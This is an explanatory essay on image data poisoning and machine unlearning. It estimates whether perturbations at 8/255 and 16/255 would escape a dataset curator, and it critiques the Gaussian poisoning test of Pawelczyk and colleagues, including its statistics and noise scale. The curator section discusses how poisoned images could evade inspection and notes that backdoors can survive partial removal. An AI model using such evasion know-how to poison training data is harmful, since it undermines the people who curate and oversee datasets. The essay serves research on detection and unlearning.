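Artists have the most to lose from visible changes, since the picture is their product. Glaze, a program from the University of Chicago, alters artworks to make an artist's style harder for image generators to imitate. Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to spoil generators that train on the altered pictures. Both limit the change by LPIPS, the network-based score described earlier, instead of a pixel norm. Glaze's developers warn that its changes still show more in art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds, where there is little texture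 to hide them. LightShed, a program presented in 2025, detects such alterations despite their low LPIPS scores and removes much of their effect.

### Do 8/255 and 16/255 suit a curator?

Whether a curator notices altered images depends on both the size of the changes and how the curator works through the set. In Zhao and colleagues' study, viewers saw single images without the originals. The table applies those viewers' hit and false-alarm rates to Pawelczyk and colleagues' targeted attack, which altered 750 CIFAR-10 images, all in one class of 5,000.

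| Limit | Images inspected | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Whole set, 50,000 | 315 | 985 | 24% |
| 16/255 | The poisoned class, 5,000 | 315 | 85 | 79% |
| 8/255 | Whole set, 50,000 | 206 | 3,398 | 6% |
| 8/255 | The poisoned class, 5,000 | 206 | 293 | 41% |

A curator who sees the whole set in random order would mostly flag clean images, as in the earlier example with 100 altered images. A curator who works class by class would flag about 100 images in each clean class and 400 in the poisoned one at 16/255, a difference that is hard to overlook. At 8/255 the counts would be 345 and 499, a smaller but still noticeable gap. By this estimate, a limit of 16/255 is too loose for an attacker who alters 15% of a class.

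The rates could be quite different in practice. Zhao and colleagues' viewers were looking for perturbations, and the images they saw were larger and altered by another kind of attack. A curator who only checks that images labeled "frog" show frogs would probably flag far fewer images, and might accept some grain.

Noticing the attack may not stop it, because removing the 315 flagged images would leave 435 in place. Li and colleagues cite an experiment on a simple backdoor attack in which removing a random half of the altered images and retraining did not get rid of the backdoor. They consider it impractical to find every altered image in a large dataset.

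For a curator who only checks labels, however, both limits are stricter than necessary. They rule out the aeroplane in the background and the blurred frog, which such a curator would accept. A more useful experiment would mix altered images into a class at the intended fraction, ask people to check the labels at their normal speed, and count how many altered images they relabel or remove.

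## Is Gaussian poisoning with a fixed variance invisible, and what does it measure?

Gaussian poisoning at the variance that Pawelczyk and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 is very probably visible, although they describe it as "(visually) undetectable". It can measure whether a trained network still depends on noise that someone added to its training images and recorded, even if people can see the noise.

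If someone asks a company to delete their photographs, the company might use machine unlearning to remove the photographs' influence from a trained model. Retraining without the photographs does this perfectly but takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed faster methods that only approximate the result.

### The test, step by step

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed Gaussian poisoning to check whether the cheaper methods work. On CIFAR-10 the test has six steps.

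1. A program picks 750 of the 50,000 training images at random, or 1.5%.
2. For each one it draws a noise vector ξ of 3,072 independent normal values with variance ε², adds it to the image and stores it. The label stays the same.
3. A ResNet-18 network trains on the mixture for 100 epochs.
4. An unlearning method receives the 750 noisy images as the set to forget, and may use up to a tenth of the original training compute.
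5. For the clean version of each of those images, the program computes g, the gradient of the network's error with respect to the colour values.
6. It then computes

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε‖g‖₂)

where ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the sum g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … over all the colour values. The average of I over the 750 images is the Gaussian Unlearning Score.

Running steps 5 and 6 before unlearning also shows how much there was to remove. The attack takes about half a minute on a ResNet-18, while the targeted poisons in the same paper take half an hour and the ones that lower overall accuracy take a week. The attack also requires no knowledge of the network that will be trained on the images.

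### Why unrelated noise gives a standard normal score

If the network was not trained on ξ, then g does not depend on ξ, and ⟨g, ξ⟩ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation ε‖g‖₂, like the shift that random noise causes in a linear classifier's sum. Dividing by ε‖g‖₂ gives a standard normal variable, whatever the image, the network or the size of the noise.

A network trained on x + ξ has partly memorised that noisy image, so its error should be slightly lower there than at the clean image x. To a first approximation, the error changes by ⟨g, ξ⟩ from x to x + ξ, so this product should tend to be negative. That probably explains why the paper's histograms show averages of −0.346 and −0.234, despite the positive average predicted in its text. The paper's rule flags a noise vector if I is above a threshold, so the sign has to be reversed before the rule is applied, and the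 rest of this section uses the reversed sign.

The histograms otherwise fit the theory closely. Freshly drawn noise gave an average of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 1.014. The recorded noise gave an average of 0.346 before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy gradient descent, which continues training on the other images and adds a little noise to each update. Its standard deviations were 0.997 and 0.996, so the bell curve had shifted without changing shape.

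### A faint trace in each image

A shift of 0.346 is small for any one image. If the gradient pointed exactly along the noise, the shift (I) would be about √3,072, or 55. (A worked example in the paper gives √(3,072/2), or 39, because it divides by a different quantity.) The measured average means the gradient is typically only about a third of a degree from perpendicular to the noise.

The shift converts to a detection rate in the same way as the d′ of human viewers, because both compare two equal bell curves. If the threshold lets through 1% of fresh noise vectors, the share of recorded ones above it is

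1 − Φ(2.326 − μ)

where μ is the shift and 2.326 is the point that a standard normal number exceeds 1% of the time.

before unlearning: 1 − Φ(2.326 − 0.346) = 1 − Φ(1.980) = 2.4%

after unlearning: 1 − Φ(2.326 − 0.234) = 1 − Φ(2.092) = 1.8%

Of the 750 recorded vectors, about 18 would pass the threshold before unlearning and 14 after it, compared with 7 or 8 if the network had never trained on any of them. Nobody could tell from these counts whether the network had trained on a particular image.

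The average over all 750 images is much more informative. If the noise is unrelated to the network, that average has a standard deviation of 1/√750, or 0.037. The measured average is 0.346 before unlearning, which is 9.5 standard deviations from zero, and it is still 6.4 standard deviations from zero afterward, so chance can't explain either value. A comment in the paper's algorithm describes the average as having a standard normal distribution, but this is true only of the individual products. If the average did have a standard deviation of 1, a value of 0.346 would be well within the range expected by chance.

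### Eight unlearning methods

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods and averaged most results over eight runs. The table gives detection rates at 1% false positives for the six methods with exact published figures. A perfect method would lower the detection rate to 1% and match the 89.9% accuracy of a network retrained without the noisy images.

| Method | What it does | Detection rate | Test accuracy |
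|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% | – |
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the other images | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| CFk | The same, for the last three layers only | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| EUk | Retrains the last three layers from scratch | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | Lowers error on the other images, raises it on the noisy ones | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises error on the noisy images | 1.8% | 62.1% |
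| Noisy gradient descent | Continues training with noise in each update | 1.5% | 87.3% |

The first three methods had essentially no effect. The rate before unlearning ranged from 2.6% to 3.1% as the poisoned fraction varied between 1.5% and 2.5%, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points don't matter. The remaining methods, SCRUB and SSD, also left the noise detectable. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on the other images and disagree on the noisy ones. SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the noisy images, but none of the settings tested removed the trace.

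Noisy gradient descent did best, removing most of the excess over 1%, but it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Its result of 1.5% is below the 1.8% calculated from the histogram. The researchers tried two noise levels for this method, and either that or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference.

Gradient ascent shows why the score should be reported with the accuracy. It lowered the detection rate to 1.8% by badly damaging the network. Replacing every weight with a random number would lower the rate to 1%, but that would not be successful unlearning.

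These failures may occur because training on other images rarely moves a network in the direction needed to forget the poison. In a linear regression experiment, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that updates from clean data were nearly at right angles to the change that would have undone the poisoning. The experiment used poisons designed to lower overall accuracy, so it supports the explanation for Gaussian noise only by analogy, although fresh noise has even less in common with other images.

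A more common check on unlearning, the membership inference attack, classifies an image as training data if the network's error on it is low. At low false-positive rates, the simple version of this attack did no better than chance even before unlearning, so every unlearning method would have passed. The Gaussian test does detect some signal, though only weakly on single images.

### How large is a variance of 0.32?

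Pawelczyk and colleagues set ε² to 0.32 for CIFAR-10. They use this number as a variance in their formula and algorithm, but call it a "standard deviation" in a figure caption. They also don't state the pixel scale. The table gives figures, before any clipping, for each possible reading. Where the noise is added to standardised pixels, we take the standard deviation of the original colour values to be 0.25.

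| Reading of 0.32 | σ, levels out of 255 | L2 size, 32×32 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, 0-to-1 scale | 144 | 31.4 | 4.9 dB |
| Standard deviation, 0-to-1 scale | 82 | 17.7 | 9.9 dB |
| Variance, standardised pixels | 36 | 7.8 | 17.0 dB |
| Standard deviation, standardised pixels | 20 | 4.4 | 21.9 dB |
| For comparison: every value changed by 16/255 | 16 | 3.5 | 24.0 dB |

The last row is the presumed limit for the paper's targeted poisons. Even under the interpretation of 0.32 that gives the least noise, the noise has an L2 norm more than a quarter above that limit and changes 43% of the colour values by more than 16 levels. If 0.32 is the variance on standardised pixels, the L2 norm is more than twice the limit, and about two thirds of the values change by more than 16 levels.

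The third row is the most likely reading, because the formula, the algorithm and the list of settings all give 0.32 as a variance, and programs for CIFAR-10 usually standardise the pixels before training. Checking the researchers' released code, OpenUnlearn, would settle whether the program adds the noise before or after standardisation, and whether it multiplies standard normal values by 0.32 or by its square root. The divisor also matters, because some CIFAR-10 programs use about 0.20 instead of 0.25, which would lower 36 levels to 29 and 20 levels to 16.

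The noise would be invisible if colour values ran from 0 to 255, but few people train networks on that scale. A variance of 0.32 would then mean a σ of 0.57 levels, and rounding to whole levels would erase well over half of the changes.

### "(Visually) undetectable"

The paper reports no viewing test to support this description, and the likely noise levels are evidence against it. The mildest reading in the table, a σ of 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, equals the middle severity of Gaussian noise in the CIFAR-10 corruption benchmark. The most likely reading, 0.14, is well above that benchmark's highest severity. If the stated value is a variance on the 0-to-1 scale, σ is 0.57, which exceeds the harshest noise in ImageNet-C.

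Most viewers who had the original beside them noticed attacks at 16/255. Those attacks had a different pattern, and grain looks finer in CIFAR-10's thumbnails, so the detection rates don't transfer directly. Still, people looking for noise would very likely notice 36 levels of it in a patch of sky.

A person who checks only the labels might well accept the images, since the subject of most pictures should still be recognisable at 20 or 36 levels. The 750 images are also spread over all ten classes, about 75 in each, so no single class would stand out as it does under a targeted attack. "Label-preserving" would be easier to defend than "undetectable", at least on the two standardised readings.

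The network's good accuracy doesn't show that the noise is faint. Even if the noise had made all 750 images unreadable, the network would have had 49,250 clean ones to learn from.

### Who needs the noise to be invisible?

An engineer testing an unlearning method doesn't need the noise to be invisible, because there is no curator to deceive. The statistic doesn't depend on faint noise either, since dividing by ε gives unrelated noise the same standard normal distribution at any σ. The size of the noise can affect how strong a trace it leaves in the network, whether or not people can see it.

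Invisibility would matter to someone using the method in secret, such as a photographer who posts slightly noisy pictures to find out later whether a company trained on them. The photographer would also face the problem that an image file can't hold Gaussian noise exactly. The paper's formula adds noise without clipping, but saving the picture clips and rounds the result. The surviving noise then depends on the picture, so the score for unrelated noise may no longer average zero. The photographer could correct for this by comparing the score with scores for fresh noise clipped in the same way.

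The other problem is the number of images needed. At a shift of 0.346, it takes about 75 noisy images for the average to be three standard deviations from zero, and at 0.234 it takes about 164. Larger images may help, because the score rose, with diminishing returns, as Pawelczyk and colleagues increased the image size from 26×26 to 32×32. A smaller σ might weaken the trace, but the paper doesn't report how the score changes with σ.

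### What a score near zero would prove

A clearly non-zero average is good evidence that the network still depends on the recorded noise, but an average near zero is weaker evidence that it no longer does. This is because the test uses one gradient per image, taken at the clean image, and the network could retain information about the noise that doesn't appear in that gradient.

The score also measures traces of the noise rather than of the image it was added to. An unlearning method might remove the effect of the noise but leave what the network learned about a face, or the reverse. Noisy images may be harder or easier to unlearn than clean ones, so the detection rates in the table don't translate into rates for the clean photographs that people ask companies to delete.

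### Later uses

Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, used the score as one of three measures of how long a network takes to forget images. They ranked training images by an estimate of how much each had influenced the network, based on the image's gradients during training. By all three measures, the network needed more epochs of further training to forget groups of more influential images. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose their images at random, so their results cover a mixture of images that are easy and hard to forget.

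Sepahvand and colleagues also read 0.32 as a variance, but they found that smaller values suited their setup better on the same dataset and type of network, and settled on 0.062. That gives a σ of about 16 levels if the pixels are standardised, or 63 if they are scaled from 0 to 1. The test can therefore work with less noise than the original paper used, but even this amount isn't clearly invisible. By their description, they don't divide the score by σ, so their scores need to be divided by 0.25, their σ, to be comparable with 0.346.

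Researchers have also applied the method to text, where visibility isn't an issue because they add the noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues did this with film reviews, and Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later reused the code in *Train Once, Answer All* for what they call Gaussian watermarks in language model pretraining.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) then tested a new unlearning method, PINT, using Gaussian poisons in a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. PINT changes the model until its internal activations are statistically independent of the text it should forget. It made the poison undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness on clean text, compared with at most 63% for six other methods. The failures on CIFAR-10 therefore don't hold for every model and method, though nobody has yet shown the same success on images.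 As before, "undetectable" means only that this one test did not detect the poison.

### A variance of 0.01 beside a worst-case attack

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, instead use Gaussian noise of fixed variance to measure over-unlearning, which is damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. After an unlearning method has removed a whole class, they add the noise to images of that class and compare the probabilities that the original and unlearned networks assign to the remaining classes. A bigger difference means more damage. They never train on the noise and don't need to record it.

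The main perturbation is projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 0.03, and the alternative is Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01. That variance means a σ of 0.1, so if both use the same pixel scale, the noise has at least 3.3 times the L2 size of the attack, even though 0.01 is the smaller number.

This mismatch does little harm here because Ha and colleagues wanted to know whether both perturbations would rank unlearning methods alike, and they mostly do. Across the ten methods, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100. The largest disagreement is over a method that retrains the network with random labels. It ranks fifth-least damaging under the attack and eighth under noise on CIFAR-10.

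On CIFAR-10, the noise gave a higher damage score than the attack for six of the ten methods. But the noise was over three times as large, so these scores don't show that the attack's carefully chosen pattern adds nothing. A fair comparison would need a σ of at most 0.03, or a variance of at most 0.0009.
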